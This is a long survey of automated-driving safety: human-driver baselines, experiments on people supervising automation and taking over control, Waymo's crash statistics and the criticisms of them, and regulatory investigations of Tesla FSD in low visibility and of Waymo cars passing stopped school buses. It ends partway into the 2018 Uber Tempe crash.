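"Better than a human driver" can refer to several kinds of driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts two of them in its discussion of Santa Monica: a driver who is always attentive and one who adjusts to the setting. How well Waymo does depends heavily on which one we compare it with.

| Human baseline | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|
| The drivers in 36 fatal crashes, who by selection all crashed | Avoids 32 of the 36 in simulation |
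| Average drivers, including tired and drunk ones | 68% fewer crashes per mile |
| An attentive driver starting from the car's own speed | Avoids 12 of 16 urgent cases, against 10 |
| A careful driver who slows down beforehand | No measured result |

The second figure comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study of fleet records by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, but unlike comparisons with NIEON, it includes the effect of how cautiously the cars and people drive.

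Average drivers are the right comparison for judging whether replacing them would reduce crashes, but we need the careful driver to decide whether a particular car drove well enough past a particular school. Under United Nations rules, automated vehicles should similarly match a "competent and careful" human driver. The rules offer two simulated drivers for turning that phrase into numbers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) question how competent and careful these simulated drivers are in the subtitle of *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*.

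Using a careful driver as the baseline can also make the standard impossible to meet, because after a crash people can easily imagine a driver who would have gone slightly slower. To avoid this, researchers could record how fast drivers with good safety records pass schools at drop-off, and use those speeds to set the baseline before looking at any crash.

Machines did best where the task was well defined, as in the search with a fixed budget, or where a fraction of a second mattered, as in emergency braking. People did best in the virtual fog, where they beat planners that couldn't explore, but a program with people's habits then did slightly better than they had. Experienced drivers may still be better than machines at noticing that a street requires caution before anything has gone wrong, but none of these experiments measured that in people or machines.

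## Experiments on people supervising automation

When driving is automated, a person usually watches the machine and stays ready to step in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement gives people a job they are badly placed to do.

### The tasks left over

Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, mostly monitoring and dealing with abnormal conditions. Operators then lose the routine work that kept them in practice. Their timing deteriorates, so when they take over they may overcorrect and set the plant oscillating. They can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. They also start without a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before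 their shift to get that feel.

Reliable systems make this worse because their operators rarely practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, but researchers have since tested parts of it. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. The pilots' hand flying held up well, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. So Bainbridge seems to have been more right about knowledge than about physical skill. But airline pilots all learn to fly by hand, and she worried most about later generations of operators who had never controlled the process themselves.

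### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She was drawing on Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, in which people watched a pointer step around a blank dial and pressed a key when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that, a milder decline than her wording suggests. But the pointer made 12 double jumps every half-hour, while a good automated car might go for months without a dangerous error.

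In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how the reliability of automation affects how well people monitor it. Participants did two flight tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. People caught 82% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. When they only had to watch the gauges, they detected faults well in both conditions. This showed that they could see the faults but had stopped looking for them because the consistent automation let them attend to other things.

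People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

People may also stop checking other sources once they have an automated aid. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task with accurate instruments, and gave some of them a computer that announced most of the events they had to respond to. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had only the instruments missed 3% of the same events.

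A more reliable system can be safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a car's software makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and its supervisor catches 80% of them, leaving 20. Better software makes only 20 errors over the same distance, but the supervisor has grown used to it and catches 35%, or 7, leaving 13. An engineer who still assumed that the supervisor catches 80% would underestimate the remaining danger, expecting 4 uncaught errors instead of 13. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had this kind of supervising job.

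Bainbridge advised leaving monitoring to alarms, adding further alarms to detect when the first ones fail, and designing automation that fails obviously. She thought adding fake failures to keep people alert would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system.

### How long a takeover takes

A takeover request is an alarm that signals the driver to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, researchers timed how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a request or a critical event. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car travelling at 120 km/h covers 91 metres. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

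Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what speeds people up or slows them down.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| A phone or other device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| A visual task with the hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request with sound instead of a visual one only | −1.41 s |
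| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |

The figures for closed eyes, sound and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers took over from the automation more slowly when they had more time to do so, since they could check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. A quick takeover may therefore be a sign of an emergency, and Zhang and colleagues don't think designers should necessarily aim for quick takeovers.

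The average takeover time probably understates how long drivers would take in a real first emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of them had practised. Drivers who never reacted had no takeover time, so the average excludes them. Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers. If takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 6% of drivers would need more than 5 seconds and 1% more than 7. Zhang and colleagues caution against using their results to decide how much warning time is safe.

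Only five of the studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) compares the simulator takeover times with those from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator figure. But their drivers were testing the cars and had to watch the road, while many simulator participants were reading or using a phone, so we can't tell from this gap how much difference a real car makes.

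In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 people follow another car towards roadworks on a test track. Each person did this twice while driving manually, once after a short period of automation and once after a long one. The request to take over came before the roadworks were visible. Everyone switched the automation off in good time and nobody crashed, though people drove slightly faster after automation than in the manual runs. The after-effects were smaller than in simulator studies, which could be because of the real car or the early warning.

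### Hands on the wheel

Some researchers measure how long a driver takes to put her hands back on the wheel, which she can do before she knows what is happening. Others, including Liang and colleagues, measure the time until her first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time people need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, perhaps because it is close to a reflex. A frightened driver can also turn the wheel 2 degrees by reflex, so even the stricter measure doesn't prove that she understands the road.

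In 2017, Zhenji Lu and colleagues tested how long people need to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and say how fast each was going. People's accuracy about positions stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. In a simulator study that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over from the automation to steer steadily again.

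Two or three seconds is enough time for a driver to act, but not to know which lane is free and whether a car in it is catching up. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds' warning, but the researchers who first tested that figure found that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation when they acted. Liang and colleagues report that other studies recommend 5 to 15 seconds. On average, that leaves about 6 seconds after a typical driver has taken over. Much longer warnings can backfire, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake the request to take over for a false alarm.

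By Schoettle's figures, a car's sensors don't reach far enough to give that much notice at motorway speeds. The car can still give that much notice of an exit on its map, or perhaps of a fog bank that other vehicles have reported, but not of a stopped lorry that it has to detect itself.

Drivers supervising automation may fail to act even when they are watching the road with their hands on the wheel. In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues reported in 2018, people supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. After 30 minutes the car in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking straight at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Many apparently expected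 the car to deal with it. Cameras that track a driver's gaze and sensors that check for hands on the wheel would not have detected a problem.

### Showing drivers the machine's doubt

Drivers might expect less of a car that displayed its own uncertainty. In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers supervise a simulated car in snow. One group saw a continuous gauge of how well the car could cope with the conditions. Compared with the other group, these drivers trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road, but they took control faster when they needed to.

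Johannes Beller and colleagues published a similar simulator experiment the same year. Their display showed a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol responded with more time left before a collision. But these drivers trusted the car more. The results don't necessarily conflict, since drivers ought to trust a car more on a clear road and less in snow, and a single trust rating can't show whether they do. Alexander Kunze and colleagues found in 2019 that drivers with an uncertainty display took over more safely but had a higher workload, because they had to keep checking the display.

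These are small simulator studies that predate current driving software. A more serious weakness is that the experimenters decided when the automation would struggle, so they could make the display accurate. Real software may classify a police horse as a cyclist with high confidence, and the gauge would then show high confidence just before the failure. Helldin's drivers used the gauge as a reason to look away. If they did the same with a badly calibrated gauge, they would be looking away when the software was wrong but the gauge showed high confidence.

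A well-calibrated confidence display can also fail to improve people's decisions. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to guess whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, using advice from an AI that displayed its confidence. People followed the advice more when the confidence was high, as they should, but their final answers were no more accurate. Knowing when a machine is likely to be wrong helps only if the person can do better in those cases or can reduce the risk, for example by slowing a car.

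### Supervising from a distance

A remote operator usually starts with no knowledge of the scene and has to build it up from video. Lu's experiment gives a rough idea of how long that takes, though its clips showed simple motorway traffic from a single viewpoint. A junction full of cones and confused drivers would presumably take longer to understand.

When an operator drives a car remotely, delay interferes with every correction she makes. In a 2019 study, Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive a simulated car with different delays. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse, although a varying delay wasn't consistently harmful. At 17 mph, a car moves 2.3 metres in that time. The operator therefore sees an out-of-date view of the road, and she may turn the wheel again before she has seen the effect of the first turn. Remote assistance, in which the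 operator advises the car instead of steering it, avoids this problem because a slow answer only makes the car wait.

Companies would like one person to look after many vehicles. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of the limit in 2003, which they called fan-out:

*number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If a car runs for 59 minutes between requests and each request takes a minute, the formula gives 60 cars per operator.

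That works only if no two cars need help at the same time. If requests come at random, the operator would be busy with another car for about 90% of them. With 20 cars, the operator would still be busy for about 30%. The calculation also assumes that the cars run into trouble independently, but fog or a power cut affects all of them at once.

Watching several machines also divides a person's attention. In a 2010 US Army study, Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes and Zhihua Qu had people look for targets through the cameras of simulated ground robots. With eight robots instead of four, people found fewer targets and were less aware of what was going on. A software assistant that replanned the robots' routes saved time but didn't help people find more targets. Robotaxi fleet operators mostly answer requests instead of searching, so they may cope with more vehicles, but they then rely on the cars to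 detect their own problems.

### When a pair beats the better partner

All these arrangements rest on the assumption that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, checked this against 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured the difference in performance with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive figure in the table means the combination did better.

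| People with AI, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating something | +0.19, which could be chance |

AI helped people, but on average it would have been better to leave the task to whichever of the two did better alone. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

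In two experiments with the same design, people advised by an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. If the errors were independent, the person or the AI, or both, would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The difficulty was choosing which to believe. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

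The loss seems to persist with newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it disappears if we count only the experiments from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review, and found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. That figure comes from the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

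Very few of these experiments resemble driving. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, whereas a supervising driver steps in only occasionally. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when mistakes differ so much in severity. Suppose a supervisor prevents 8 collisions and brakes needlessly 1,000 times. She has made the car's decisions less accurate overall, but by the figures in the earlier parked-van example, she has prevented 8,000 units of harm and caused 5,000. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth keeping a person to prevent rare, very serious errors, even if the AI is better on average.

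That defence works only if people are good at the cases the machine handles badly. There is little evidence on this, and it is not encouraging. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data.

### Feedback, training and the division of labour

The losses may partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback, which people could use to learn when to trust the AI.

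When people had both explanations and feedback, the person and the automation together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). No study varied feedback within a single experiment, so another difference between the studies could explain the gap. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that would settle the question.

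If they are right, this is good news for a radiologist who later learns what the biopsy showed. It helps a driver less, because someone who takes over from a car rarely finds out what the car would have done, and a supervisor who does nothing gets no feedback until the car fails. For faults that engineers can't foresee and simulate, Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow procedures and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the procedures lack. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) develops this idea, arguing that training, procedures and automation work only because people vary what they do.

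Giving each partner a different part of the task might help more than asking one to check the other. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review divided the task in advance, too few to show an effect. In the much larger 2026 collection, dividing the work was associated with better results compared with the stronger partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

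In remote assistance for self-driving cars, a person only answers the car's questions, such as whether a police officer's wave means "go" or "stop", so she doesn't have to stay alert for hours or take the wheel within two seconds. But the car won't request help if its software misreads the wave and registers no uncertainty.

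## Crash and safety records of deployed vehicles

Crash records cover all of an ordinary drive, including how early a car slows down, how other drivers respond to it and whether remote assistance helps. Simulated emergencies and supervision experiments leave out most of the drive.

### 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

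| Crashes in which | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| somebody was injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| an airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| somebody was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| a pedestrian was injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Waymo shows its intervals on charts but doesn't print the values. The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation, which estimates how much a count could vary by chance. The calculation treats the human benchmark rate as exact, so the intervals don't account for errors in that rate.

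The largest reduction in number was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The smallest percentage reduction, 48%, was in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. These made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the totals don't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which the car behind hit the Waymo.

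Percentage reductions for single cities can be misleading. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and a modestly higher 0.86 in Los Angeles. Those rates are 90% and 65% below the human benchmarks, and the reductions differ mainly because the benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

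Waymo did this analysis itself, following the methods of a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), whose lead researchers also work for Waymo. The crash reports come from Waymo too, though NHTSA requires companies to file them and can investigate if it suspects gaps. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which doesn't work for Waymo, used a different definition of a crash and found the smaller reduction of 68% mentioned earlier.

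### Matching the human miles

Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to make the comparison fairer to both sides. It leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven few miles, and counts only passenger vehicles.

Human drivers' crashes are also reported less completely. Robotaxi companies must report even minor contact, while NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. The correction is based on a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

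The correction for location accounts for robotaxis doing much of their driving in busy areas. Suppose people in a city do half their driving in a suburb with one injury crash per million miles and half in a centre with five, so the city average is three. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 4.2. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles would then be 76% below that benchmark, but only 67% below the city average.

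Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make it look about 1.7 times as high, relative to human drivers, as it really is.

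### What critics dispute

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo deliberately leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records don't include such vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it excludes cases such as two other cars colliding while avoiding a robotaxi that stopped abruptly.

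Another complaint is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. In insurance claims, at least, the age of the cars accounts for little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models.

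The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the benchmark sets the human crash rate too low and understates Waymo's advantage. Bad weather could have the opposite effect. If a company parks its cars during a storm while people keep driving, only the human crash rate includes the storm's crashes.

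Waymo pools data from all its software versions, reasoning that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for a firm result. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but an average over years of driving can hide a fault introduced in one release.

None of these objections seems large enough to account for an 82% reduction in injury crashes, particularly since the airbag figures are similar and need no correction for unreported injuries. The objections matter more when someone uses the average as evidence about a particular place, hour or type of scene.

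### Dusk, turning and weather

Waymo's totals don't separate crashes by light or weather, so they give only indirect evidence about how the cars perform when their sensors are unreliable. A 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries would be hard to achieve with a car that often failed to detect people. But none of the five areas gets much snow, and most of the miles were presumably driven in clear weather.

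In 2024 Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, of the University of Central Florida, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes with similar circumstances. They concluded that automated driving was safer in most situations, but that crashes were 5.25 times as likely as with human drivers at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely when turning. They suggested that shadows and changing light might interfere with the sensors.

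The study had no mileage data, so those numbers describe the mix of crashes rather than crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes over some distance, 40 of them at dawn or dusk. A fleet with 80% fewer crashes has 200 over the same distance. If the odds that one of its crashes happens at dawn or dusk are 5.25 times as high, it has about 36 such crashes, slightly fewer than the human drivers. The fleet might also do more of its driving at those hours. The lack of mileage data also weakens the study's favourable findings, since a small share of crashes in the rain could mean that the cars handle rain well or that they seldom drive in it.

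The data had other problems. Many of the automated cars were test vehicles with a safety driver on board, and their companies reported minor bumps that a human driver would not report. The result is also out of date, because the cars and software have changed so much. Waymo's figures are the closest thing to a follow-up that includes mileage. They show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, although intersection crashes are not the same category as turning crashes. Waymo's figures can't be used to check the result for dawn and dusk, because that would require human mileage by hour.

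### Why people crash

The usual figure for human error comes from the US National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators examined 5,470 crashes and chose one "critical reason" for each. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, according to Santokh Singh's 2015 summary for NHTSA.

Recognition errors, such as distraction or failing to look properly, accounted for 41% of the critical reasons assigned to drivers. Decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap, accounted for 33%. Poor control of the car made up 11%, and sleep or other incapacity 7%.

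The survey's 94% figure is based on critical reasons, and a critical reason is the last failure before a crash. NHTSA warns against treating it as the cause or as a finding of fault, so the survey doesn't support the common claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. For example, a driver doing 40 mph into low sun might see a pedestrian too late at a badly lit crossing. An investigator might record a recognition error, although a slower approach or better lighting might also have prevented the crash.

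The survey can't show how often poor visibility contributes to crashes. Investigators gave glare, a blocked view, or fog, rain or snow as the critical reason in under 1% of cases, but they could easily have recorded a crash in which the sun dazzled the driver as a recognition error. The survey also left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m.

Researchers at the IIHS reanalysed the survey in 2020 to estimate how many crashes automated cars could prevent. Failures of sensing and perceiving were the sole cause of 24% of the crashes, and incapacity accounted for another 10%. Perfect sensors and constant alertness would therefore prevent about a third. Preventing the rest would also depend on how the car drove, including its speed in poor visibility. This agrees with Koopman's view that a careful approach matters more than quick reflexes.

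### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Investigation files can show that an error recurs, even when its rate per mile is unknown. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving described earlier, which covered about 2.4 million cars at the time. The supervised version of the system requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary.

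In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla FSD to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether the system can detect when visibility becomes poor and alert the driver in time. The file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the analysis covers 3.2 million cars.

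In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the software also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Drivers in the takeover experiments took an average of 2.72 seconds just to respond, so an alert immediately before impact is of little use.

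Tesla updated its detection software after the fatal crash. Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The agency also thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes because of limits in how the company labels its data.

These nine crashes don't provide a failure rate, because nobody has published how many miles drivers covered with the system on in fog or glare. When the system warned in time and the driver took over, the agency had no crash to record, so the file can't show how often the detector works. It does show that the same failure happened in more than one car, each with a driver who was supposed to catch it.

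On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking for more information about late or missing alerts. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek, says that Tesla had until 12 August to answer. It also says that the request covers an internal document with a title along the lines of "Radar Saves Us", and a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If so, the change went against the takeover research, in which people responded 1.41 seconds sooner to requests with sound. The document's title alone doesn't establish what Tesla's engineers found. When NHTSA sent the request, the investigation was still open and the agency had not ordered a recall.

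### Stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already.

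Waymo explained why its cars had failed to wait for school buses in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Software that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car would stop or slow for a school bus, wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

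The car detected the bus but wrongly predicted what it would do, so better cameras would not have prevented the incident. With Waymo's fix, the car no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for the bus's lights and stop arm. This protects children even when the car's prediction about the bus is wrong.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. It also reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

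On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin again passed a stopped school bus, in clear daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus and sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had requested help with a doubtful scene, and the agent's wrong answer made its behaviour worse.

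Five human drivers also passed the same bus, including one following the Waymo. Human drivers can perform poorly too, though that doesn't make the robotaxi's conduct acceptable. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another case on 25 March, when children were boarding.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin officials had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta officials had documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

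Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on somebody recording the violation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's file keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB's separate investigation is also unfinished, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

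### Good on average, bad in rare scenes

The 12 citations in the recall filing fell within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is roughly 0.8 citations per million miles, slightly more than Waymo's rate of injury crashes. No car hit anybody, so the violations did not add to Waymo's crash totals. A fleet can therefore have an excellent crash record while repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children.

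A low overall crash rate can also hide a high rate in rare conditions. Suppose that 1% of a fleet's miles are in fog and that people have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in both fog and clear air. If the fleet crashes five times as often as people do in fog, it has 18.85 crashes per million foggy miles. It can still match Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 if its rate in clear air is about 0.49. Its overall rate would then be 82% lower than the human rate, although passengers would be much safer with a human driver in fog.

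More driving helps, but slowly. If an event happens at an average rate of *λ* per mile and one occurrence doesn't affect the next, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is

*P(none) = e^(−λn)*

If an event happens at a rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ* therefore takes about *3/λ* miles without the event. The last column assumes a fleet that drives four million miles a week.

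| Rate to rule out | Miles without the event | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million miles | 3 million | 5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | about 17 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 14 years |

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit stopped traffic. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million. The calculation counts deaths regardless of who was at fault. Waymo says it doesn't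 yet have enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

The arithmetic also holds only if the car stays the same. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, before the release that made cars drive past school buses. The fault could not have shown up in those miles because the cars didn't have it yet. Strictly, engineers would have to restart the count after any update that could affect the event being counted, although they can carry over some evidence if they know what has changed.

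Counting encounters gives a result much sooner than counting miles. To be 95% confident that a car fails at fewer than one in 100 stopped school buses, a company needs 299 consecutive encounters without a failure. At one encounter per 10,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would reach that number in about five days. The encounters would have to include buses in rain, in low sun and half hidden behind lorries, or the result would apply only to easy encounters.

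## Accidents and incidents examined in detail

Fleet records show how often cars crash but seldom why. Investigators who reconstruct a single accident can often establish, second by second, what the sensors detected, how the software or crew interpreted it and what they did next. The five cases here involve three self-driving fleets, an airliner and a missile system.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

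On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The road was dry and lit by street lights.

The sensors worked, but the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, far enough to stop with ordinary braking.

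| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switching between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
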